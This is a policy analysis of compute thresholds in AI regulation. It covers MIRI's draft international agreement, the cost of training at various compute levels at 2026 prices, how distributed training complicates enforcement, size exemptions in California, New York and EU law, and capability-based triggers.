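MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, and a ban that took effect afterwards might be too late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the thresholds are so low mainly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI system that can do AI research by itself. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore set the ban below the compute used to train the frontier models of 2025, even though it didn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

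Practical considerations also affected the choice. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that someone might notice, and about a week to reach 10^22, which is more compute than a hobbyist would use by accident. Both figures assume that the chips run at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 18 days to reach 10^22.

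The low numbers are also meant to leave a margin for efficiency gains during the one or two years MIRI expects to pass before the agreement takes effect. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a model that would have taken 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods. At MIRI's own later estimate of 20x a year, the range would be 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper end is close to Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, so the ban could permit models about as capable as the largest of early 2025. MIRI didn't regard those models as dangerous enough to ban, so this wouldn't defeat the agreement from the start, but it would use up most of the margin.

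### Restricting research instead of lowering the number

MIRI's draft is meant to slow the research that raises $g$, so that the threshold doesn't have to be lowered indefinitely. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make a long halt work.

Lowering the threshold creates a problem because smaller clusters become worth monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022. If that requirement fell by a factor of three each year, an equally capable model would need only about 1,000 two years later. If the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters had to fall at the same rate, it would drop from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. The law would eventually cover ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring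 those morally undesirable even if governments could do it.

If research restrictions reduced the yearly gain from 3x to 1.2x, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need to fall only to 4 × 10^23 after five years, instead of 4 × 10^21. The restrictions would also reduce the risk of a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3x a year. They also worry that a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no threshold would cover it.

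It is much less certain whether governments could enforce such restrictions. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the banned research, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Barnett agrees that some restrictions would probably be necessary for any halt longer than a few months, but describes several ways they could fail. Researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and governments might refuse to open classified programmes to foreign inspectors. If AI systems learned to do the research, interviewing people would achieve much less.

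Some of the work behind recent progress, such as filtering a dataset or generating better examples, may also be harder to recognise as AI research than a new model design. MIRI's draft includes data curation and generation in its definition of frontier methods. But it also lets existing models stay in use, which makes the draft easier to accept. A developer could therefore train a new model on the outputs of strong existing models with less than 10^24 FLOP, unless inspectors refused to approve distillation.

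These restrictions only make sense alongside something close to a ban. For a law that requires notification and testing, a somewhat outdated threshold does far less damage than government control over what computer scientists may study.

### What the formula takes for granted

To use the formula, a regulator has to choose $T_0$, the compute needed for a dangerous ability at the start. As Hooker pointed out, scaling laws don't provide this. The regulator could wait until tests find a dangerous ability in a real model and then use that model's compute as $T_0$. That is reasonable for deciding which later models need testing or safeguards, but it doesn't work for a ban meant to prevent the first such model, so MIRI's number has to be a cautious guess.

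To use the formula, a regulator also needs a timely measurement of $g$. Suppose it compares the compute of two models released a year apart with the same test scores, and each compute figure is off by a factor of 2.2, the average error in Epoch's estimates from test scores. If the errors are independent, the estimate of $g$ will typically be off by a factor of about three, so a true gain of 3x could easily be measured as no gain or as 9x. Comparing many models would reduce the error, but developers soon reach the top scores on old tests, so the tests keep changing. If a usable estimate takes a year, the threshold will also be too high by a full year's gain.

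Mandatory reporting would reduce the error for models above the threshold, but the catch-up rate depends on small, efficient models below it. MIRI's middle band partly addresses this because inspectors would see every declared run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could notice when models trained with the same compute were improving. An ordinary law could do something similar by requiring developers well below the main threshold to report only their compute and a few standard test results.

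The last assumption is that the old level of ability stays dangerous. Society may adapt to some dangers and not to others. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies may always favour the attacker, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage first. This argument is strong if the level is superintelligence, because a world that couldn't survive the first such system probably couldn't survive the tenth. It is much weaker for a threshold that tracks GPT-4, which people used for years without a catastrophe.

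### Formula, committee or margin

A legislature could lower the threshold by a fixed formula, let a committee lower it after regular reviews, or set a low threshold at the start and never change it. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is just dangerous enough to cover at the start. The table shows how far each design's threshold would be above the right level if the true gain were 3x or 10x a year. It assumes that the committee measures perfectly and always agrees.

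| Design | True gain of 3x | True gain of 10x |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that lowers the threshold 3x a year | Exact | 37 times too high after three years |
| Committee that corrects it once a year | Up to 3 times too high just before each meeting | Up to 10 times too high just before each meeting |
| Fixed threshold of 10^24, a tenfold margin | 2.7 times too high after three years | 100 times too high after three years |

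Developers can plan around the formula and nobody can block it, but it works only if the legislature guessed $g$ correctly. It also needs a floor, or the threshold will eventually fall to the absurd values at the bottom of the first table. A committee can react to a sudden improvement or to evidence that progress has slowed, but a real committee would measure progress badly and might fail to agree. The margin requires no measurement once it is in place and protects against a jump like the Transformer from the first day. However, it makes the law cover weaker models than necessary at first, and if progress runs at 10x a year, the protection lasts only twelve months.

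A yearly review combined with a margin would work better than any of these alone. Suppose the committee set the threshold each year at a tenth of its best estimate of the dangerous level. The threshold would stay low enough until the next review as long as the yearly gain, multiplied by the factor of any overestimate, was no more than ten. For a reporting duty, that protection seems worth the extra paperwork. For a prohibition, the committee would be banning models with as little as a tenth of the compute it considers dangerous, which is justifiable only if the danger is as grave as MIRI believes.

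## Which firms, laboratories and individuals a falling threshold reaches

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to organisations that can spend about $19 million on renting chips for one model. At 10^23 it would reach anyone who can spend about $190,000, and at 10^21 anyone who can spend about $2,000. A ratcheting threshold falls from 10^25 to 10^23 in just over four years if efficiency improves 3x a year, and in two years if it improves 10x a year.

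### What each level costs at 2026 prices

The table assumes that developers rent Nvidia H100s and run them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. It also assumes a price of $2.74 per chip-hour, which was the mid-October value of an index of actual rentals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Training compute | H100s and time | Rental cost | Who could pay |
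|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 for 90 days | $190 million | Large developer |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 for 90 days | $19 million | Large developer or very well-funded start-up |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 for 90 days | $1.9 million | Funded start-up |
| 10^23 FLOP | 33 for 90 days | $190,000 | Small start-up or well-funded university group |
| 10^22 FLOP | 8 for 37 days | $19,000 | Ordinary university group or small business |
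| 10^21 FLOP | 1 for 29 days | $1,900 | Hobbyist |

The last column is a judgement, and the costs cover only one successful run. They exclude salaries, data and failed experiments, which for a new company can easily exceed the rental bill.

Many customers would also pay more than $2.74. The median advertised price that same week was $3.53, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 to $4.50 on 1 October. At $4.50, 10^24 FLOP costs $3.2 million. Newer chips lower the cost only a little. Nebius charges $8.50 for a B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so each operation costs about 17% less.

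MIRI puts the cost of 10^24 FLOP lower, at around a million dollars. Its draft agreement bases its cost estimates on B200s at October 2025 prices, 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which probably explains most of the difference.

Chip rental prices have risen in 2026, although chips normally lose value as they age. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and that even six-year-old A100s cost more than at the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the price of the newer B300 rose from $4.55 an hour in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell 7%.

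Compute prices affect any forecast of whom a threshold will reach. Matching GPT-4 with 7 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $1.35 million at the October rental price, rather than the $270,000 implied by the older hardware trend, in which the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Small developers are still catching up, but more slowly than that trend suggests. Over a year, a threefold efficiency gain outweighs a 35% price rise and cuts the cost of matching a given model by more than half.

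### Sixteen chips for five years

The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at full 16-bit speed, but five years at 40% utilisation:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.40} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 1{,}830 \text{ days}.$$

An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and the draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer who trained in 8-bit could reach the threshold in two and a half years.

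Improving methods are one of the main reasons not to run a cluster for five years to train one model. If efficiency triples each year, a developer who waits four years and then trains for one uses a fifth of the compute but has methods 81 times as efficient, which is equivalent to about 16 times the compute of the five-year run. MIRI's agreement would remove this reason, because it would also restrict the research that produces those gains. If the yearly gain fell to 1.2x, waiting would leave the developer with less than half the equivalent compute, and the five-year run would be the better plan.

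Buying such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues note that individuals rarely own one, so the rule on clusters would affect few ordinary people. The draft's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, where approval and monitoring begin, is easier to reach because a rented run of that size costs $19,000. The cloud company could notice a rented run, but a run on chips in a private building could go unnoticed.

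### When the threshold reaches one gaming card

Suppose someone owns one consumer graphics card that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s, day and night, for a year. The total is

$$10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This is a high speed for Nvidia's RTX 4090, which peaks at about 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the usual kind of 16-bit training. It is more realistic for the newer RTX 5090, which peaks at about 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

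A threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP has to fall by a factor of about 3,200 to reach that card. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ a year and the speed of a card at a given price by a factor of $h$, this takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 3200}{\ln g + \ln h}$$

years. The last column of the table uses the hardware trend above, which makes $h$ about 1.39.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Same card throughout | With hardware gains |
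|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 6x | 4.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 10x | 3.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 16x | 2.9 years | 2.6 years |

Hardware matters less than the choice of $g$, and possibly less than the table shows. The RTX 5090, released more than two years after the RTX 4090, is about 27% faster at this kind of training, but its list price was 25% higher, so buyers got almost no extra speed per dollar.

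People can also rent an RTX 4090 instead of buying one. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a Chinese platform charged 1.92 yuan an hour for the card and a university charged 1.2 yuan. At the platform's price, a year of continuous use would cost about 17,000 yuan, or roughly $2,400. Doing the same number of operations on rented H100s would cost about $6,000.

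Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores the parameter, its gradient and several running averages. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, enough for at most 1.5 billion parameters before counting the training data. A common rule of thumb is that developers get the most from a fixed amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. For 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, that means a model of about 5 billion parameters, which would need about 80 gigabytes.

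The owner could instead train a model of one billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens. That model would use the same compute as the larger one, and so count the same under the law, but it would be weaker. Engineers can also save memory by storing some values less precisely or moving them to the computer's main memory, though this usually slows training. A hobbyist with limited memory can therefore still reach the threshold, but with a less capable model than the threshold suggests.

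If a dangerous ability depends on knowledge that only a larger model can store, a ratcheting threshold could fall low enough to cover a gaming card years before the card could produce a model with that ability.

### Training over many sites

A group of hobbyists could combine their graphics cards, and a company could spread a training run over several small clusters to avoid notice. Communication between machines is an obstacle to both, because in ordinary training every machine processes some data, works out how the parameters should change, and shares the result with the others before any of them takes the next step.

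Each shared update for a model of one billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which takes more than five minutes to send over a home connection that uploads 50 megabits a second. If each card needs 30 seconds to process its share of the data, the card spends over 90% of its time waiting.

Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo in 2023 that greatly reduces this problem. Each machine takes many steps on its own before sharing the combined change. In their tests, eight groups of machines trained a model as well as ordinary methods while communicating 500 times less. With 500 steps between updates, the cards in the example would wait only about 2% of the time.

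The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. Up to 14 machines, each with eight H100s, ran at once across three continents, and the company reported a utilisation of about 36% to 41%, which would be normal inside one data centre. The parameter method puts the training compute at 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run is good evidence that distance is no longer a barrier at this scale, but much weaker evidence about frontier training, since Grok-3 used more than 7,000 times as much compute a few months later.

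INTELLECT-1 suggests that MIRI's draft agreement could be hard to enforce. Each machine had half as many chips as it would need to count as a monitored cluster on its own. The draft also treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second or work together on one job. Under that definition, INTELLECT-1's machines would count as one cluster of 112 chips. But an inspector would have to know that the machines were working together, and slower communication leaves less traffic to detect. At 40% utilisation, 112 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under nine months.

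Gaming cards are a less likely route. About 320 of them running for a year would reach 10^24 FLOP, but DiLoCo normally requires each card to hold a complete copy of the model, which again limits the model to about a billion parameters. Splitting a larger model between homes is possible but requires far more communication. Training over many sites most benefits actors who can afford several small clusters of data-centre chips.

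Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines because most of the work is generating answers, which each machine can do separately. In 2025, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used volunteers' machines to help train an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. A rule on modifying models may therefore be harder to enforce than a rule on training new ones.

### Running a model that someone else trained

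Most people with a powerful graphics card use it for games or to run existing models, and a training threshold doesn't apply to either. Meta trained Llama 3 8B with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take one card running at 10^14 FLOP/s about 230 years. The same card can hold a compressed copy of the finished model in about 5 gigabytes and run it to answer questions within seconds.

A hobbyist who wants a dangerous ability can download a model that has it, if one exists, and pay only for the electricity to run it, so the hobbyists who most worry regulators are probably not training models. A training threshold, however low, can stop only the developer who would have trained the model and published its weights, not the people who download it.

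A law could also cover possession and use, as Miotti's draft treaty does, but the number of people it reached would then depend little on the cost of training. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this and leaves modest fine-tuning legal. Training Llama 3 8B on another 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 1/2,000 of the draft's lowest limit and would take half a day on the card.

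### How many models there are at lower levels

In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 FLOP and listed 33 above 10^25. Only 156 of the 324 met its criteria for notable models, so a regulator relying on a list of well-known models would miss more than half of the models covered by a 10^23 threshold.

The table separates counts from guesses.

| Models above | Count | Guess for October 2026 |
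|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 | 100 to 500 |
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 in May 2025 | 700 to 1,600 |
| 10^22 FLOP | "Hundreds" in March 2024 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP | None | 6,000 to 60,000 |

The counts come from Scher and colleagues for 10^24, Epoch for 10^23 and Rahman and colleagues for 10^22, and all three include estimates of undisclosed training compute. The guesses for 10^24 and 10^23 depend on a growth rate. In March 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models confirmed to be above 10^23 and another 86 that might have been. From then until May 2025, the total grew about 1.8-fold a year if all 86 were above 10^23, or about 3.3-fold a year if none were. The higher rate is probably an overestimate, because Epoch was also getting better at finding models.

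The guesses for the last two rows rest on less evidence. In mid-2025 there were about three to six times as many models above 10^23 FLOP as above 10^24. They apply the same ratio to each further tenfold drop in the threshold, an assumption nobody has tested. Most training runs at 10^21 FLOP are experiments that developers never announce, and a law that applied to training rather than release would cover those as well.

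Even by the firmer estimates, a lower threshold would add to a regulator's workload. If the European AI Office's safety unit had 100 staff, each person would be responsible for 7 to 16 models with the threshold for the heaviest duties at 10^23, and 20 to 100 models with it at 10^22.

The developers would also differ. Of the 81 models, industry alone developed 71, companies and universities together developed six, and universities and governments developed two each. Universities could in principle pay for runs of 10^23 FLOP, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars then as now, but they hardly ever did. A threshold would have to fall to about 10^22 FLOP before it affected many academic groups.

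A falling threshold would reach developers of open models much earlier. Anyone could download the weights of 38 of the 81 models, and 86% of those 38 lay between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Lowering the threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would have raised the number of open models covered from about five to all 38. Twelve of the 38 were Chinese. If the concern is that an ability will spread, these are the models to look at, since nobody can recall them after release. Small companies and researchers also depend on them.

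### Exempting small developers

Lawmakers usually exempt small developers through a size condition, which applies a duty only to developers whose spending, revenue or number of users exceeds some amount. The condition they choose affects which developers are exempt.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The amount of compute that meets the cost condition changes with those prices. At the low 2024 rental rate that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could exceed the compute threshold and still be exempt. A chip shortage has since raised prices, and at October 2026 rates $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The bill would therefore have become stricter, since the cost condition would no longer exempt anyone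 above 10^26.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and so also leaves out smaller models. SB 53 replaces the model-cost criterion with one based on the developer's revenue, including that of affiliated companies, and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure.

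A revenue test is easy to check, and it spares universities and young companies even if computing becomes very cheap. But revenue measures past sales, which can be a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still have only SB 53's lighter duties.

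The EU uses user counts to bring models under its systemic-risk rules, not to exempt developers. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, it must consider the model's reach. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the Act gives no figure for it.

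*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the Commission could measure a model's reach. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an article that a model wrote doesn't count, because if it did, almost everyone online would be within the reach of every major model.

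Each month, companies that give people access to models would report how many users had sent each model more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up each model's figures across companies, which matters for open models because many companies may host the same one. Röttger and colleagues reject public substitutes such as download counts because these don't show how many people still use a model. They also reject surveys because people rarely know which version of a model they are using.

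They suggest that companies with at least a few thousand users should report, and they expect this would cover hundreds of companies. The number of users would affect a model's classification only once it reached the millions. Nobody knows how many models have that many users in Europe, so they propose collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold. They prefer counting users to measuring revenue or staff because a small company can serve many people.

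This is a sensible way to find models whose small faults add up, such as a political bias that slightly shifts the views of millions. Röttger and colleagues say that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that such models needn't be near the frontier. User numbers can mislead about the dangers that compute thresholds mainly address, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even with one user. The proposal also leaves out people who run a model privately, since they would barely change a total in the millions.

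A fourth approach regulates developers instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed it in 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and gave $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development as an example of where duties might begin. They argue that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses models it hasn't released. A company-wide rule also avoids many of the problems of counting compute, because it covers every model the company makes, whether the model's abilities came from pre-training, distillation or long reasoning.

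To see what each rule leaves out, suppose that two developers each spend about $10 million renting compute to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and that both models have the same dangerous ability. One is a start-up with 40 employees, no revenue and a few hundred users. The other has billions in revenue, a research budget above $1 billion and millions of users, including many businesses in Europe.

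| Rule | Start-up's model | Large company's model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Exempt | Exempt |
| SB 53's heaviest duties: 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Exempt | Exempt |
| EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt |
| EU presumption from business users | Exempt | High market impact presumed |
| Carnegie proposal | Exempt | Covered |
| Threshold that has fallen to 10^24 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
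| The same threshold with a $500 million revenue condition | Exempt | Covered |

Only the falling threshold without a size condition catches the start-up, unless the Commission designates its model individually.

The last row matters most for designing a ratchet. The size condition exempts the developers that the lower threshold was meant to reach, so lowering the threshold only brings in more of the large companies' smaller models. Lawmakers can avoid this by applying the size condition only to expensive duties and requiring every developer above the threshold to notify the regulator. SB 53 is built this way, although its threshold is far too high for the lighter duties to reach a small developer.

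### Whether low thresholds protect the largest companies

Some compliance costs don't shrink with the model. Suppose that evaluating a model and documenting its risks costs $1 million, an invented but reasonable figure. This adds about 0.5% to the cost of renting compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run, 5% at 10^25, 50% at 10^24 and 500% at 10^23. If a ratcheting threshold extended the EU's heaviest duties to models trained with 10^23 FLOP, large companies would hardly notice the expense, but many of their potential challengers would give up.

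Critics of SB 1047, including Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, made a version of this argument. It was a weak argument against that bill, because a start-up that could spend $100 million on one model could afford the paperwork. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it would have protected them. The argument is much stronger against a threshold a hundred or a thousand times lower.

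A prohibition can favor companies that already have large models. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, so a company that had trained one with 10^26 FLOP could keep selling it, while newcomers could legally use no more than 10^24 FLOP to train a competitor. The owner of a closed model could also improve it with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, which competitors could not do without its weights.

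The draft would also take away the large companies' main advantage, the ability to afford training runs that nobody else can, because a run at the limit would cost only $1.9 million. Hundreds of start-ups could compete on nearly equal terms to build new models. Whether the prohibition protected incumbents would therefore depend on how long their old models stayed better than anything a newcomer could build, and the agreement's research restrictions are designed to make that a long time. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry, and allow for exemptions in areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These exemptions would help specialised firms but not a company trying to build a better general-purpose model.

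People usually defend a low threshold by saying that it does little harm if it only triggers a report, and this is convincing down to about 10^23 FLOP. If a report takes $5,000 of someone's time, it adds less than 3% to the cost of a run at 10^23, about a quarter at 10^22, and more than 200% at 10^21. Below 10^23, even a short form becomes a reason not to do the run, and a regulator would need to exempt research or stop lowering the threshold.

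The developer's actual obligations also matter more than whether the law calls them reporting. Under MIRI's draft, a developer seeking approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit a compute estimate and give officials access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must then visit the facility and approve the run in writing. A company spending $1.9 million on a run could perhaps bear the delay, but for a university group whose run costs $19,000, the process would come close to a ban.

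## Whether capability triggers avoid the problem

A capability trigger bases legal duties on what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. The regulator then doesn't need to estimate algorithmic efficiency, because a test measures the model's ability directly. But the number of models with a given ability still grows every year, and someone still has to decide which models to test, which in practice means using a compute threshold again.

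### From a harmful task to a legal duty

To write a capability trigger, a lawmaker has to name a harmful task, choose a test and a pass mark, decide when developers must run the test, and specify which duties follow if the model passes. For example, a hypothetical rule on hacking might require developers to test each model on 20 well-defended practice networks before release. If the model broke into at least 5, its developer would have to secure the weights and restrict who can use it.

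AI companies already have capability triggers in their own safety policies. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The framework requires safeguards before release for models at either level, and also during development for Critical models.

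In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so for any model. Seven months later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, since a model could help a capable group without helping it make a novel weapon. But much depends on where Anthropic draws the line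 between the levels, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it. A company's policy also doesn't bind other developers who build models with the same ability.

### The European rule is already a capability trigger

Under Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable tools and benchmarks. Exceeding 10^25 FLOP of training compute only creates a presumption that a model meets this condition. A model trained with much less compute could also meet it, and Article 52 would then oblige its provider to notify the European Commission. But nobody has specified which test to use or what score is high enough, so a provider below 10^25 FLOP has no clear way to tell whether it must notify.

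The European Commission can also designate a model individually if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. Test results and user numbers come later. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

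A model like DeepSeek's is the obvious candidate for designation based on capabilities. Discussing it in 2025, the Commission's spokesman said that the AI Office could designate models on that basis and that benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider designating such a model, whether or not it met the threshold.

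The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have published one or to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP. It may not do either soon. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document had de-prioritised the criteria for designating models with systemic risk.

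### A score for high-impact capabilities

The most detailed proposal for a European test comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another external study for the Joint Research Centre. They combine the results of several public tests into one score. Their example uses more than 30 models and four tests:

- MMLU-Pro, the broad test of knowledge and reasoning mentioned earlier
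- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour each
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics test
- HumanEval, a set of programming problems

To weight the tests, they use principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. With each result written as a fraction from 0 to 1, the score is

$$S = 2.60\,\text{MMLU} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA} + 2.30\,\text{MATH} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25.$$

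The regulator then picks a reference model that it considers just advanced enough to regulate. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example.

A model that gets 75% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-diamond, 60% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval has a score of 1.50, so the rule covers it. The rule doesn't cover a model that gets 70%, 42%, 50% and 85% on the same tests, because its score is 0.78.

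Most models would never need the whole set of tests. A developer would start with MMLU-Pro and stop if the model scored below 65%. Otherwise, the developer would run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed both would go on to the remaining tests, including two expensive ones in which the model works as an agent on software and machine-learning tasks.

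Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that a score like this may be more robust than training compute, partly because it reflects the quality of the data. It would identify an unusually good small model, which addresses Hooker's main complaint about compute. But the score doesn't measure danger. The researchers consider only whether a model is among the most advanced, and they point out that coding tests would be a poor way to assess abilities in biology.

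### A fixed level of ability catches what an accurate ratchet catches

Suppose a dangerous ability takes $T_0$ FLOP at the start and efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ a year. Let $e$ be the efficiency of one particular training run compared with the average at that time. After $t$ years, a model trained with $C$ FLOP has the ability if

$$C \times e \times g^t \geq T_0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C \geq \frac{T_0}{e\,g^t}.$$

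For an average run, $e$ is 1 and the condition becomes the formula for a ratcheting threshold. A test for the ability therefore catches the same widening group as a ratchet that uses the right $g$, but the regulator doesn't need to know $g$.

If efficiency triples every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start takes an average developer 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP after four years, which costs about $235,000 at the October 2026 rental price. A small start-up can pay that. If it trains a model with that ability, a capability trigger imposes the same duties and compliance costs on it as a falling compute threshold would.

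A capability trigger would cover a faster-growing group of models than a static compute threshold. With about 15 new models a year in each tenfold band of compute, the number of new models covered each year would rise by about 16 annually under the capability trigger, compared with about nine under the static threshold. Both numbers rise as the largest models use more compute, but the capability trigger also covers smaller models as they gain the capability.

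A capability trigger does improve the choice of models within the group. If the average run sits in the middle of the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found between efficient and inefficient runs, an efficient run is about 6.4 times as efficient as average. After two years, the ratcheting threshold in this example would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. An efficient run would produce a model with the ability at 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while an inefficient run would need 7.1 × 10^24. The threshold could therefore miss an efficient model that has the ability and cover an inefficient one that lacks it, whereas an accurate capability test would classify both correctly.

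That is an advantage for a law with expensive duties. It doesn't help a lawmaker who worries that a falling threshold will eventually cover small companies and universities, because by then they will be able to build models with the capability the law targets. The lawmaker then has to decide whether that capability is still dangerous, which testing a model can't determine.

### When the best models set the level

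The EU's definition instead compares a model with the best models of the day, so the standard rises as those models improve. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, contains the same definition. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that the set of covered models may change as the state of the art changes and society adapts.

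Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the tests and the threshold every six months, so that the threshold always separates the most advanced group from everyone else. An update could in theory lower the threshold, but they call this "counter-intuitive" because models keep getting better. They suggest OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as reference models for a simpler version of their score. If the regulator switched to either one, GPT-4o and any small model that had just caught up with it would probably fall below the threshold.

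A capability trigger that is set relative to the frontier's test scores has the same weakness as a frontier-relative compute threshold, because it covers a dangerous ability only while few models have it. Its one clear advantage is that it covers a model like DeepSeek's, which gets close to the frontier with much less compute.

A trigger set relative to the best models' scores may also limit the regulator's workload less well than one set relative to the largest training run. Few companies can afford a training run a tenth the size of the largest, but many can get fairly close to the best models' scores by distilling those models. If 60 developers did that in one year, the regulator would have to either supervise 60 models or set the threshold so close to the top score that tiny differences decided who was covered.

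### Results come after training

MIRI's draft agreement limits compute rather than capability because a developer has to train a model to find out what it can do, and by then it may be too late. MIRI also points out that a developer is less likely to cross a compute threshold by accident than a capability threshold.

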